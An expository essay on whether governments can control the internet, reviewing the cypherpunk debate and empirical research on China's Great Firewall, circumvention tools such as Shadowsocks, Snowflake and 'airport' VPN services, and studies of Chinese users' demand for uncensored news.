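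Kerr thought the cases refuted the claim that law is unenforceable online but explained too little about when enforcement works. He suggested that this depends on whom the law regulates, how expensive and politically difficult enforcement is, how much compliance the law needs, and which side is ahead in the technical arms race. The last factor partly supports the cypherpunks, because either side can take the lead. Another review, Mueller's *The New Cyber-Conservatism* (2006), was more hostile, and its title accused the book of "premature triumphalism".

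Later events have mostly supported Goldsmith and Wu. A paper from the Hoover Institution cites governments that make companies store data locally and courts that order them to remove material. Simmons and Hulvey (2023) describe the "cyberborders" states have built from laws, practices and network equipment.

The legal scholar Julie Cohen argues in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* that a few founders personally control the largest technology companies, that these companies often defy national laws openly, and that states have come to depend on their services. This is a reason for doubt, because pressure on an intermediary works only if the intermediary is weaker than the state. It is probably less of a problem for China, where the large platforms are domestic and the police can reach their owners.

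### Pompey and the pirates

Bret Devereaux, a historian of the ancient world, reached a similar conclusion without relying on technical details. In *Fireside Friday, February 4, 2022* (2022), a post on his blog ACOUP, he thought cryptocurrencies would largely fail to create an economy outside the state, even if the software did everything its promoters promised. The owner of the coins lives in the physical world, which he calls "meatspace", along with the food, the utility bills and the servers, so a government that cannot reach the wallet can still arrest the owner.

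His historical comparison is with piracy in the Mediterranean, which became a serious problem after Rome had destroyed the other naval powers. The Romans began trying to suppress it in 102 BC but repeatedly failed. The sea was too big to search, and whenever they attacked the ports in one region, the pirates moved to another. In 67 BC Rome gave Pompey command of the whole Mediterranean and of the land up to 50 miles from the coast. He attacked the harbours instead of the ships, which left the pirates with nowhere to go. He offered good terms to those who changed sides and resettled them inland. The campaign took three months of the three years Rome had given him.

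On this view, the sea had seemed beyond Rome's reach only because Rome had not yet committed enough force to it. The law did not protect the pirates either. Pompey's command broke with Roman tradition and was arguably unconstitutional, but people saw a crisis and gave it to him anyway. The cypherpunks won their fight over encryption exports because American officials obeyed the courts, and Devereaux would expect that restraint to weaken as the threat grew. He argues that as a system gains users, it threatens the state more, and the state commits more resources to fighting it. Moving abroad does not help much either, because a small country cannot protect its guests from a great power, and a country strong enough to protect them will want something in return.

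Pompey could attack every harbour, but a modern censor such as Beijing cannot send troops to a data centre in Virginia. It does control its own territory, where the users live. Rome also took 35 years to find a method that worked, and a pirate who retired rich in 70 BC had personally won. The theory is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a state failed because it did not try hard enough. A fair test needs a government that plainly cared about the result and spent heavily on it.

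### Tools that few people wanted

In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1* (2013), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed that digital privacy got worse after the "code rebels" had beaten the American government over encryption. Force cannot easily explain this decline, because the government had just stopped using it. Narayanan argued that democratic governments rule, roughly speaking, with the consent of the governed, so few citizens want tools that would upset the balance of power. *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2* gives insufficient demand as his main explanation for the failure of the cypherpunks' project.

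He contrasted it with the encryption that protects a credit card number. The buyer, the shop and the bank all want the number kept safe, and this use has been a great success. When encryption hides people from companies or governments, the parties don't share a goal in this way. The more ambitious schemes, such as a new kind of money, also needed many dissatisfied people to adopt them together.

Narayanan did not think people were indifferent to privacy. He blamed the limited adoption of more modest tools on other obstacles, including software that was hard to use and businesses that made money from personal data. A 1999 study had found that most people could not use PGP, the program Zimmermann released to make encryption common. Narayanan had led a project that alerted friends when they were near each other without revealing their location to the company running the service. He saw no good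 way to advertise it, because users are suspicious of a promise that sounds impossible. WhatsApp has since found one way around this problem by turning on encryption for more than a billion people, who did not have to ask for or understand it. Their privacy now depends partly on a company that governments can threaten or block.

Narayanan's explanation is that people do not use a tool they do not want, even when it is legal and free, and this would be true even if there were no police. It therefore competes with Goldsmith's and Devereaux's explanations as well as with May's prediction. Low VPN use in a country could mean that the censor is strong or that most people are content with what they can already read. Narayanan made an exception for oppressive governments, where he thought such tools mattered, and cited the success of Tor, a network that hides whom its users are contacting by passing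 their traffic through several relays. Researchers have since tried to measure whether people under such governments want uncensored news much more than others do.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that experts can defeat most software controls and that governments can arrest people. They disagree on six points that evidence can help settle.

- **Can a censor find hidden traffic?** Fiore thought that a censor could not tell one encrypted connection from another. Goldsmith thought that a government can find whatever its citizens can find. For the cypherpunks to be right, hiding has to stay cheaper than searching for years on end.
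- **Is partial control enough?** One copy that gets through a filter can spread, so a cypherpunk may regard a filter with a hole in it as a failure. Goldsmith and Wu regard it as a success if most people never look for the hole. If Narayanan is right about demand, many people will not look even when it is easy to find.
- **Do states learn?** Dai expected privacy technology to mature until no government could catch up. But governments can also hire programmers, buy equipment and correct their mistakes.
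- **What survives when the connection is cut?** May believed that no country could afford to disconnect. Devereaux points out that the state controls the wires between even the most widely dispersed machines. If a government does cut them, the outcome depends on what people can still send by other means and on how long the country can bear the cost.
- **Does force reach the person?** Hughes argued that beating secrets out of a whole population would take too much labour, and hidden names were supposed to protect individuals. Devereaux replies that everyone has a body and has to eat. Arrests and seizures of cryptocurrency bear directly on this.
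- **Does control of the network change who rules?** Clinton expected the internet to spread liberty, and a government that censors it presumably believes that censorship makes its own position safer. Both could be mistaken if power depends mainly on soldiers, money or the loyalty of officials.

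## Whether a censor can find hidden traffic: China

China has been the hardest test of Fiore's view that encrypted connections all look alike to a censor. Its government spends heavily on filtering and has faced skilled opponents for more than twenty years. The filtering system, usually called the Great Firewall, is a collection of separate machines and methods. Most of the machines are at the international gateways, so they miss domestic traffic.

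### Names, addresses and keywords

The firewall's older methods resemble those of other censors. It discards packets sent to forbidden addresses and tampers with the directory. When a phone in China asks a foreign resolver for a forbidden name, a machine at the border sends a forged reply, which usually arrives before the genuine one because the machine is nearer. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from 2002 of forged replies that all contained the same wrong address. Software could in principle recognise that address and wait for the real answer. The censors later used a growing set of false addresses, which made this harder.

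The firewall also searches unencrypted text for forbidden names and keywords, and breaks the connection when it finds one. As websites moved to HTTPS, the site's name became the main text left to search. On 10 July 2024 Wu, Zohaib and colleagues opened connections from several Chinese cities to servers in Singapore and the United States, using the names of the 10,000 most popular websites. The national firewall broke the connections for about 479 of those names. When the researchers repeated the test from the United States into China, it did so for only 411. The names it blocked only from the inside included google.com, nyt.com and docker.com, so a test from abroad would have missed them. Docker makes tools that programmers use daily, so the fear of collateral damage that keeps GitHub open evidently does not protect every such site.

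### Probing suspected servers

Blocking names does not stop someone who reaches the forbidden site through a server abroad, so the censor also has to find those servers. Tor publishes the addresses of most of its relays, which makes them easy to block. Its developers therefore added bridges, relays left off the public list whose addresses users receive a few at a time.

*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) reports that the censor responded in 2012 by having the firewall look for an unusual list of encryption methods in the opening message that Tor's software sent. Because a match was only a clue, a machine working for the censor then connected to the suspected server and tried to use it as a bridge. If the server worked as one, the firewall blocked it. This technique, called active probing, lets the censor avoid blocking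 innocent servers. *CensorLess* describes China as the only country known to use it.

Developers of evasion tools responded with servers that hide from strangers the fact that they are proxies. Some act as a proxy only after the user proves knowledge of a secret, and others react the same way to every unexpected message. In May 2019 the firewall began to combine traffic analysis with probes against Shadowsocks, a proxy protocol popular in China. It flagged suspicious connections by the length and randomness of their first packet, then sent the servers several kinds of probe. By September 2020 the improved servers were withstanding this method, and they continued to do so for about fourteen months.

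### Traffic that resembles nothing known

A tool can disguise traffic by imitating something the censor permits or by avoiding any pattern the censor forbids. Imitation is difficult because the tool must copy many small details of a real browser's behavior, and one mistake is enough to identify a fake. Many tools, including Shadowsocks and obfs4, which disguises Tor traffic, therefore encrypt every byte from the start of the connection. Ordinary HTTPS begins with a partly readable message, but these tools send only what appears to be random data, which matches nothing on a censor's list of forbidden patterns.

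On 6 November 2021, two days before the ruling party's Central Committee was due to meet, users in China reported that their Shadowsocks servers had stopped working. The firewall was now blocking fully encrypted connections within moments, and in more than 99 per cent of tests by Wu, Sippe and colleagues it did so without sending a probe first. To find out how, they sent made-up packets from rented servers in Beijing to their own servers in San Francisco and recorded which ones led to a block.

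The researchers began with 256 packets, one for each possible byte, and each packet repeated its byte 100 times. A byte is a group of eight bits, each of them a 1 or a 0. Only 40 of the packets caused blocking, and all 40 used bytes with four 1s and four 0s. The other 30 bytes with four 1s stand for printable characters (English letters, digits and common punctuation), and the firewall let those through. The researchers then mixed two bytes that hadn't caused blocking on their own, one with seven 1s and the other with a single 1. This made the average four 1s per byte, and the firewall blocked the connection.

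After many more such tests, they concluded that the firewall left a connection alone if its first packet met any of these conditions:

- The average number of 1s per byte is at most 3.4 or at least 4.6.
- The first six bytes are all printable.
- More than half the bytes are printable.
- More than 20 printable bytes come in a row.
- The opening bytes match HTTP, the ordinary language of the web, or TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS.

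The censor had listed the features of ordinary traffic and blocked traffic that didn't match, without finding a pattern shared by all the evasion tools.

### Counting the 1s

Wu, Sippe and colleagues illustrate the first condition with these six bytes:

01001001, 11111010, 11100011, 10010001, 01011100, 10000011

The six bytes contain 3, 6, 5, 3, 4 and 3 ones, a total of 24 and an average of exactly 4. Random data tends towards this average because each of the eight bits in a byte is as likely to be a 1 as a 0. About three in ten random strings of six bytes would fall outside the suspect range, compared with about three in a thousand strings of 50 bytes and practically none of 200 bytes. Good encryption produces data that looks random, so better encryption does not help the user pass this test.

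Ordinary traffic is usually less balanced. The opening message of one version of the Chrome browser averaged only 1.56 ones per byte, because it contained many filler zeros. English text is closer to random by this measure. The letters of "hello" contain 3, 4, 4, 4 and 6 ones, an average of 4.2, so a censor who only counted ones would have blocked it. This is presumably why the printable characters have their own conditions. Chinese characters have none, and the firewall blocked every string of them that the researchers sent in the two usual encodings. The researchers suggest that such text rarely appears at the start of a connection, or that recognising it was too much trouble.

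After a detection, the firewall discarded everything the user sent to the same port on that server for up to three minutes. It blocked about 26 per cent of the connections that met its criteria, apparently at random. Even this rate could disrupt browsing, because opening a single web page can require many connections. If each has a 26 per cent chance of being blocked, the chance of making ten in a row without a block is about one in twenty.

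### What a small error rate costs

To estimate the collateral damage, Wu, Sippe and colleagues applied the five conditions to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, without blocking any of them. They expected very few people there to use evasion tools. The conditions would have blocked about 0.6 per cent of the connections. Many of these began with the same few bytes, unlike random data, so most were probably innocent. The researchers then sent 442,928 of the openings they had collected through the real firewall with random data attached. It blocked all but one, which suggests that their five conditions were close to the real ones. An American campus is an imperfect model of China's foreign traffic, so the true rate there could be higher or lower.

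An error rate of 0.6 per cent can be ruinous when evasion is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country makes a billion foreign connections a day, a million of them through evasion tools. A detector that catches every evader and wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of the other 999 million connections would block 1 million evading connections and 5,994,000 innocent ones, so about six in seven blocked connections would be innocent. If one in a hundred of the wrongly blocked connections was part of a business deal, and each failure cost $50, the country would lose about $3 million a day, or $1.1 billion a year. This estimate leaves out losses from foreign firms that move elsewhere because their software keeps failing.

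The censor can improve these figures by choosing which connections to examine. People who set up proxies usually rent small servers from hosting companies, while most people in the example rarely connect to such servers. Suppose 90 per cent of evading connections and 2 per cent of innocent ones go to the hosting companies' addresses, and the censor examines a quarter of the connections to those addresses.

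| Invented example, per day | All foreign traffic | A quarter of traffic to hosting companies |
|---|---|---|
| Evading connections blocked | 1,000,000 | 225,000 |
| Innocent connections blocked | 5,994,000 | 29,970 |
| Share of blocked connections that are innocent | 86% | 12% |
| Cost of failed business | about $3 million | about $15,000 |

The censor's choice of which addresses to examine changes the share of blocked traffic that is innocent. Examining only a quarter of the traffic doesn't change that share, but it reduces the total amount of innocent traffic blocked. It still disrupts evaders, because they repeatedly connect to the same server.

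The real firewall worked much like this. Wu, Sippe and colleagues tested 5.5 million foreign addresses and found that it affected 2 per cent of them. These belonged largely to hosting companies such as Linode and Digital Ocean. It hardly affected Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver a large share of the world's popular websites. Fiore was partly right about port 443, because the Chinese censor does avoid disrupting encrypted trade, but he underestimated how selectively it could block other traffic.

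### Ten weeks to an answer

The filter checked only the first packet, so a tool could evade it by sending six printable characters first, whatever data followed. On 13 January 2022, about ten weeks after the blocking began, the researchers privately explained this to developers of evasion tools. By the next day, three of the developers had added the method to their software, with no changes needed on the servers. The censor could easily defeat the method by skipping the first few bytes before counting, but it still worked in China more than a year later.

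The researchers also designed a more durable countermeasure, which adds enough 1s to move the average number of 1s per byte out of the suspect range. A packet of 100 random bytes has 800 bits, of which about 400 are 1s. Adding 142 more 1s makes 542 out of 942, or slightly more than 4.6 per byte. Extra 1s at the end would be easy to spot, so the software shuffles all the bits in an order derived from the user's password, and the server reverses the shuffle. In the worst case this makes the packet about 18 per cent longer.

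In slides for a later talk, Wu, Sippe and colleagues report that the blocking stopped on 15 March 2023, two days after the end of the parliamentary session at which Xi Jinping began another term as president. Nobody outside the government knows why, but the countermeasures may have made the blocking useless, or the censor may have needed it only for a politically sensitive period. The firewall had also begun to block some TLS connections in October 2022, shortly before a party congress, apparently to catch tools disguised as ordinary web browsing.

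### Reading an encrypted introduction

QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic that many large sites now use, encrypts even its opening message, including the name of the site, which the firewall had relied on. On 7 April 2024 the firewall nevertheless began to block QUIC connections to particular sites. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, found that it was decrypting the opening messages of a huge number of connections.

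China's censor can decrypt the first message of a QUIC connection because the two computers have not yet agreed on a secret when it is sent. They work out a temporary key from a published number and another number visible in the message itself, so anyone watching can work out the same key. QUIC's designers never intended this layer to keep out a determined observer, and later traffic uses keys that an observer cannot work out. The decryption therefore does not contradict May's prediction that governments would not break strong encryption.

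The firewall has to do this calculation for each message, and it has limited computing power. According to a summary of the paper in the Circumvention Corpus, an online collection of notes on such research, the firewall saves effort by ignoring any packet whose sender's port number is no higher than the receiver's. That leaves about 30 per cent of the relevant traffic to examine but still includes more than 92 per cent of QUIC opening messages. Zohaib and colleagues found that, even with this shortcut, the blocking became less effective under moderate traffic. The list of forbidden names had 58,207 entries, about a third of which belonged to sites that did not use QUIC.

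The researchers also found that an outsider could misuse the system to cut off some traffic between computers in China and computers abroad. They reported this to China's national computer emergency team in January 2025. Somebody visited their private web page several times, but nobody replied. In March, according to the researchers' poster, the firewall stopped reacting to QUIC messages from abroad, which removed part of the danger. Meanwhile, the researchers had helped to build ways round the filter into the Firefox browser and the main QUIC-based evasion tools. Although the firewall's design is secret, a small academic team was evidently able to find faults that its own engineers had missed.

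### A province with its own firewall

Collateral damage restrains a censor only if the people choosing what to block care about the losses. In August 2023, users in Henan, China's third most populous province, began to complain that they could not open websites that worked elsewhere in the country. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues rented servers there and found a second firewall, which examined traffic leaving the province, including traffic to other parts of China. It was cruder than the national system, looking only at names in web connections, and users could get round it with small changes to their own software.

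The Henan firewall also blocked far more names than the national one. The researchers tested a million popular names every day and 227 million every week between November 2023 and March 2025, with a gap of several months. The Henan firewall blocked 4.2 million of them at some point. The national firewall blocked 741,542, according to Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025). Much of the difference came from rules that blocked whole families of addresses, such as everything ending in com.au, the usual ending for Australian businesses. Nobody has published the reasons for that rule, but a provincial office may care less about trade with Australia than a ministry in Beijing would.

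Tests from six other large Chinese cities found no similar system. A network engineer in Hebei told Radio Free Asia that similar systems had operated there and in Tibet and Xinjiang for at least four years. Researchers have not confirmed this, and none of the tested cities was in those regions. Some Chinese users may therefore face stricter censorship than the national firewall alone imposes.

### Tor's moving targets

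Goldsmith objected that disguising traffic is no use if the censor can look up the server's address as easily as the user can. Snowflake, a tool for reaching Tor, was designed to keep working even when censors find some of its addresses, because it has a very large number of them and they keep changing.

Volunteers around the world turn their browsers, phones or servers into temporary proxies. A user in a censored country first contacts a computer called the broker. The user's software can hide this contact through domain fronting, which puts the name of a permitted site in the visible part of the message and the broker's name in the encrypted part. A large hosting company that serves both then passes the message to the broker. The broker pairs the user with an available volunteer, and their machines connect directly through WebRTC, a technology that browsers use for video calls. The volunteer's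 machine passes the traffic to a Tor bridge.

Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, tested whether a censor could collect the addresses of Snowflake's volunteer proxies by pretending to be a user. For 48 days from 8 May 2025, two modified clients requested proxies from the real broker, one at most once a second and the other at most once every ten seconds. The clients never completed a connection, so the volunteers remained free for real users, and the researchers stored only scrambled versions of the addresses. In June 2025 Snowflake had on average about 160,000 volunteers behind restrictive home routers and 2,400 on better-connected machines.

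The two clients collected 21,443 addresses, almost half of them in Germany. The rate of new addresses fell from 67 per thousand replies in the first week to 18 in the last. A censor who stopped updating the list would have had 79 per cent of the addresses seen the next day, but only about 65 per cent of those seen two weeks later.

Chen and colleagues then estimated how much blocking the collected addresses would delay users. If a fraction p of the broker's replies lead to a proxy that still works, a user can expect (1 − p)/p failures before the first success. By the end of the measurements, p was about 3.6 per cent for the larger group of proxies, which gives 26.5 failures. At one attempt every three seconds, the interval in their simulations, a user could expect to wait less than a minute and a half.

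Blocking whole networks would be much worse. The volunteers are concentrated in a few internet providers, and if the censor blocked every network in which it had found one, the expected number of failures would rise to 1,349 for the larger group, a wait of more than an hour, and to 3,014 for the smaller, a wait of about two and a half hours. The damage to websites could be surprisingly small. Blocking the 1 per cent of networks that appeared most often would remove about 30 per cent of the proxies, but only about 2.5 per cent of the world's million most popular sites and none of the top 100. Most volunteers use home connections, and few people run popular websites from home. The damage rises sharply only when the censor blocks the networks of companies such as Amazon and Cloudflare.

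These figures probably understate the disruption network blocking would cause, because they count websites and leave out calls, games and other direct connections between homes. A Chinese exporter whose German customer works from home might notice the block at once. Chen and colleagues tested what any censor could do, not what China has done, and they did not block anyone.

In a more aggressive simulated attack, 32 fake users each asked for a proxy once a second and found almost 95 per cent of the proxies in 30 days. When the attacker blocked each proxy it found, 86 per cent of users' requests failed at first, although half of those succeeded within three retries. The result depended most on how quickly volunteers came and went. At a quarter of the usual rate, 99.8 per cent of requests failed at first, and at four times the usual rate, 31 per cent did.

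The censor can also join as a volunteer. The broker favoured proxies that reported few users, without checking the number. In the simulation, two fake volunteers that each reported minus one user received nearly a fifth of all requests, which would have revealed the users' addresses. Snowflake's developers stopped accepting negative numbers in April 2026. In August they added a rule that rejects proxies that request users too often, but they were still deciding what the limit should be.

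### The airport market

Many people in China evade the firewall through commercial services they call "airports". The name probably comes from the paper aeroplane in the Shadowsocks logo, and it also gets past filters that catch "VPN". *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,667 people who regularly evade the firewall. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 55 per cent used airports while 55 per cent had set up their own proxies. The survey recruited through online groups devoted to evasion, so its respondents are probably more skilled than most users.

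A search of Telegram and a scan of the web found 3,431 sales sites, although people in the trade put the number of operators at several hundred. Customers pay for a data allowance, much as they would on a mobile phone plan. The typical monthly plan offered 500 gigabytes for $4.27, and people who used only airports reported spending a median of $2.80 a month.

A typical airport has servers both inside China and abroad. The customer connects to a server in, for example, Guangdong, which is a domestic connection and so does not cross the national firewall. A server in Hong Kong or Japan fetches the foreign page. Operators say they link the two servers with the kind of private lines that telecommunications companies lease to businesses, which also avoid the firewall. Habib and colleagues could not confirm this from outside, but it fits the speeds they measured. From Beijing, the median download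 speed through an airport was 132 megabits a second, compared with 64 for a direct connection to the same uncensored file. In the slowest hour of the day, the figures were 72 and 7. If the operators are telling the truth, their traffic is mixed with traffic that China's trade requires. The government could inspect the leased lines more strictly or withdraw them, and Habib and colleagues cite a 2026 forum post warning that China Telecom was about to disconnect some.

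Airports advertise openly, and the authorities regularly shut them down. Most accept payment through Alipay or WeChat, which can identify the customer. Some operators use money-laundering services to disguise the sale, and one payment page claimed to belong to a liquor and tobacco shop. Two free software packages run 95 per cent of the sales sites, so a single flaw could expose the customers of hundreds of businesses. Several airports have already leaked data. The market survives because new operators can set up quickly with the same software.

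Many airports also censor. Of 15 that the researchers tested in August 2025, 13 blocked at least one sensitive site, 12 blocked sites connected with Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and nine blocked news outlets. One operator had suspended customers for visiting pages he considered unpatriotic. Others may hope that the police will take less interest in a service that gives access to Netflix and ChatGPT but blocks the sites of the government's worst enemies. Services that break the censor's rules can therefore still do some of its blocking.

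### The price of getting through

An expert in China can still get a message out. People who ran only their own proxies told Habib and colleagues that they spent a median of $4.60 a month, though one respondent paid several thousand dollars a month for a private fibre line to Hong Kong. Finding a tool that works is harder. When the researchers tried eight well-known tools other than airports from Beijing in August 2025, only three connected. Psiphon, Orbot (which connects phones to Tor) and three large commercial VPNs failed. The tests ran from a rented server, so a home or mobile connection could give different results.

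The providers abroad also have costs, since they must rent servers and keep replacing blocked addresses. The Tor Project spent $11,152.72 on one outside server service in February 2018. *CensorLess* proposes running proxies as short-lived programs on Amazon's computers, so that the proxies' addresses change often, and estimates that 300 of them would cost less than $3.50 a day. The censor could still block Amazon's addresses, but that would also block other services hosted there, which even China has been reluctant to do.

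No single method has lasted indefinitely. The improved Shadowsocks servers worked for about fourteen months before the firewall began to detect their traffic, and the six-character trick lasted at least thirteen. Between the two, users of those tools had no tested remedy for about ten weeks. This suggests that a skilled person can stay connected for most of any year if developers keep finding ways around each new filter. Individual evaders have clearly succeeded, and more than Goldsmith's objection would lead one to expect.

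Circumvention is least dependable on the days when it could matter most. New blocking began just before a party meeting in November 2021, and again just before a party congress in October 2022. A dissident who can wait a month will almost certainly find a way to send a document abroad, but one whose news must get out on the day of a congress would be wise to have several tools ready and to have tested them that morning.

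## Whether partial control is enough

Hughes expected that once a working tool was published, anyone in the world could use it. Such tools have been available in China for more than twenty years, but most people there don't use them, and the exact number who do is unknown. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, cite estimates of about 3 per cent of internet users in 2010 and 5 per cent of city residents in 2015. Batke and Edelson, in *IV. Evading the Locknet*, cite estimates of about 30 per cent in 2015 and 2018 and only 3 per cent in 2022. They attribute the fall to a government campaign against VPNs that began in 2017. But the two figures for 2015 differ sixfold, so part of the fall may come from different ways of counting. Even on the highest estimate, about 70 per cent of Chinese internet users did not use these tools.

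### Fear, friction and flooding

In her 2018 book *Censored*, Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that the gaps in China's firewall suit the government better than a perfect filter would, because censorship works like a tax. A cigarette tax leaves cigarettes in the shops, but people smoke less. In the same way, a censor can leave a forbidden page within reach if getting to it takes enough time, money or trouble to put people off.

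Roberts distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear means threatening to punish people who spread or read forbidden material. Friction makes the material slower, more expensive or harder to reach. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people overlook it or become confused. Suppose a factory poisons a river and a foreign newspaper reports it. A government that relied on fear would jail people for sharing the article. One that used friction would make readers use a VPN to open it, and most would give up. One that used flooding would fill their news feeds with stories about a celebrity wedding and the mayor's visit to a clean reservoir. Readers may blame a slow page on a bad connection, but a threat shows them that there is something to hide. Roberts told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding steer people elsewhere without making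 the censorship obvious.

A perfect filter would also cause more collateral damage and annoy educated people who badly want foreign information. According to the South China Morning Post's *Censorship in China*, Roberts found that people who evade the firewall tend to be richer, better educated and more interested in politics. These are also the people one would expect to lead an opposition, so letting them through carries some risk. But the firewall separates them from most of their possible audience. Roberts estimates that Twitter's market share in China is 1 to 2 per cent of what it would be if the government did not block it.

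Censors on domestic platforms also leave a good deal alone. In 2013 Roberts and two colleagues, Gary King and Jennifer Pan, reported that Chinese censors allowed criticism of the government but silenced posts connected with collective action, such as protests. With ordinary posts, it is hard to know whether the censor objected to the words or to the person who wrote them, so the three also ran a randomised experiment, published in 2014, in which they posted their own texts and watched which ones disappeared. Chen and Yang summarise both studies as showing that censors prioritise removing information about collective action. They also cite research suggesting that the central government uses the complaints it leaves online to find out what people are unhappy about. If so, censorship can succeed even when facts leak out, as long as people don't use them to organise.

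### A free way through

Roberts's theory does not settle whether people don't cross the firewall because it is inconvenient or because they don't want what it blocks. Two economists, Yuyu Chen of Peking University and David Yang of Harvard, tried to find out by making it easy to cross. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, 1,490 of them at one of the best and most liberal universities in the country. They set aside 331 who already used circumvention tools and randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups.

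| Group | Students | Free access for 18 months | Encouragement for four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The students with access received a premium tool that normally cost $25 a month, took less than a minute to set up and ran by itself. Chen and Yang recorded which foreign sites these students visited, identifying them by number instead of name, and surveyed all the groups three times. By the last survey, in April 2017, 1,372 students, including the earlier users, were still taking part.

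Access alone changed very little. Of the 313 students in the access-only group, about 172 (55 per cent) activated the tool, about 126 used it regularly, and at most six often read foreign news sites. The low activation rate was not simply a result of students ignoring their messages, because 86 per cent of those who won a free account with Youku, a Chinese video service, activated it within a week. The regular users of the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They may have come across some politics on those sites, but encryption prevented the researchers from seeing what they read there.

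### Paying people to look

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters, which introduced the students to blocked news sites and explained that these often reported events differently from Chinese ones. The newsletters had no visible effect on what the students read. Over the next two months, Chen and Yang sent four quizzes, each worth $2.50, whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Students who had activated the tool now spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the newspaper's site.

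Students kept reading after the quizzes ended in March 2016. Over the following year, regular users in the encouraged group spent 6.7 minutes a week more on the site than regular users with access alone. That is a small amount of time, but about half the 12.9 minutes that paying subscribers in the United States averaged. Reading time more than doubled in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about secret offshore companies. When the free subscriptions ran out, 23 per cent of the encouraged group paid to renew them. In the same group, 52 per cent intended to keep some tool, compared with about 21 per cent of the access-only group, who presumably wanted it for Google and entertainment.

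Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of foreign news and corrected this after trying it. The surveys support this explanation, because the encouraged group came to trust foreign outlets more and domestic ones less. But Chen and Yang admit that habit could also explain part of the result. Narayanan argued that few people want privacy tools, but he made an exception for oppressive governments. These students lived under such a government, and most showed little interest in uncensored news until they were paid to look at it.

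Reading foreign news also changed the students' opinions. The encouraged group with access reported about a fifth less trust in the central government than students who had not read it. The encouraged students were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad, compared with about 21 per cent of the other students, but they were no more likely to report joining a protest.

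### Roommates and rumours

If news is easy to copy, a few readers might be able to inform everybody else. The students in the experiment lived four to a room, so Chen and Yang could measure how much news roommates shared. When an active reader of foreign news knew about a censored event, each roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. With three roommates, that reader would inform about 0.4 people on average. Even if each of those people had three new listeners, the news would soon die out, because each person would pass it on to fewer than one other on average.

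This probably understates how far news can spread, because the students also had friends outside the room. Big stories also spread much better than average. Among students who did not have access and encouragement themselves, 56 per cent knew about the Panama Papers if none of their roommates had them either, and 78 per cent knew if one roommate did. But a student who has never heard of an event cannot ask about it, and someone who has may be afraid to bring it up. Users of circumvention tools were also clustered, with three-quarters of those who had tools before the experiment living with at least one other user.

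Chen and Yang then used these measurements to simulate giving every student free access. Free access alone raised the share who knew about the Panama Papers by only 3 points. Adding the encouragement raised it by another 30 points, to 98 per cent, and it stayed above 90 per cent after the free subscriptions ended. The simulation left out any government response, and Chen and Yang expected a scheme on that scale to provoke a crackdown. Still, it suggests that China's control depends heavily on people not knowing what they are missing. The firewall helps keep them unaware, because a foreign newspaper cannot easily advertise to readers who cannot open it.

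### Lack of interest or fear

Censorship depends on police and prisons if it works by making people afraid to look, but a government may not need to threaten people who are not interested. Chen and Yang doubt that fear held their students back. A prize of $2.50, a small reward for risking arrest, was enough to get them to read a banned newspaper. The students knew that the service logged their activity, yet most of those who used it visited pornographic sites at least once. When some of them learned in April 2016 that the government had blocked The Economist over its coverage of Chinese leaders, they spent more time reading it.

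Frightened students might also have lied in the surveys, so Chen and Yang checked with a list experiment. They gave half the students four harmless statements and asked only how many they agreed with. The other half saw the same four plus "I completely trust the central government of China." If the two averages were 2.0 and 2.3, for example, about 30 per cent must have agreed with the extra statement, although nobody could tell which students they were. By this method, 69.7 per cent did not completely trust the government. The figure was 68.9 per cent when Chen and Yang asked openly, so most students were evidently willing to admit their distrust to a researcher.

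Fear may matter more in China as a whole than this suggests. The students came mainly from a liberal, elite university, and the tool came from researchers who described it as a service that businesses used. At the other university, political pressure forced Chen and Yang to stop recruiting early. According to Batke and Edelson, many Uyghurs in the north-west can be detained for having a circumvention app on their phones. Elsewhere in China, they write, serious punishment is extremely rare but also arbitrary, so users cannot easily judge the risk. Rahayu (2020), in *A Critical Analysis On Margaret E. Roberts (2018), Censored*, also disputes Roberts's treatment of fear.

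Friction also depends on force, but the government directs that force at companies instead of readers. It forbids app stores to offer VPNs that it has not approved, and a company that refused could lose its business in China. The government has to threaten only a few firms to keep these apps out of the stores, so it avoids the problem Hughes raised, that beating secrets out of a whole population would take too much labour.

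### The Instagram block

Roberts has also supplied some of the best evidence that friction can fail. She and another political scientist, William Hobbs, studied what happened when China suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Some users attach their location to their posts, so Hobbs and Roberts could count those still posting from the mainland, who must have been using a circumvention tool.

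In Hobbs and Roberts's sample, the number of people posting on Instagram each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376 when China blocked it. The block stopped nearly half the users, and the rest found a way round it. On the Chinese iPhone store, an app called VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th place to sixth. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that members of an online forum were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials a minute. Hobbs and Roberts estimated very roughly that between 8 and 16 million people got past the firewall to stay on Instagram.

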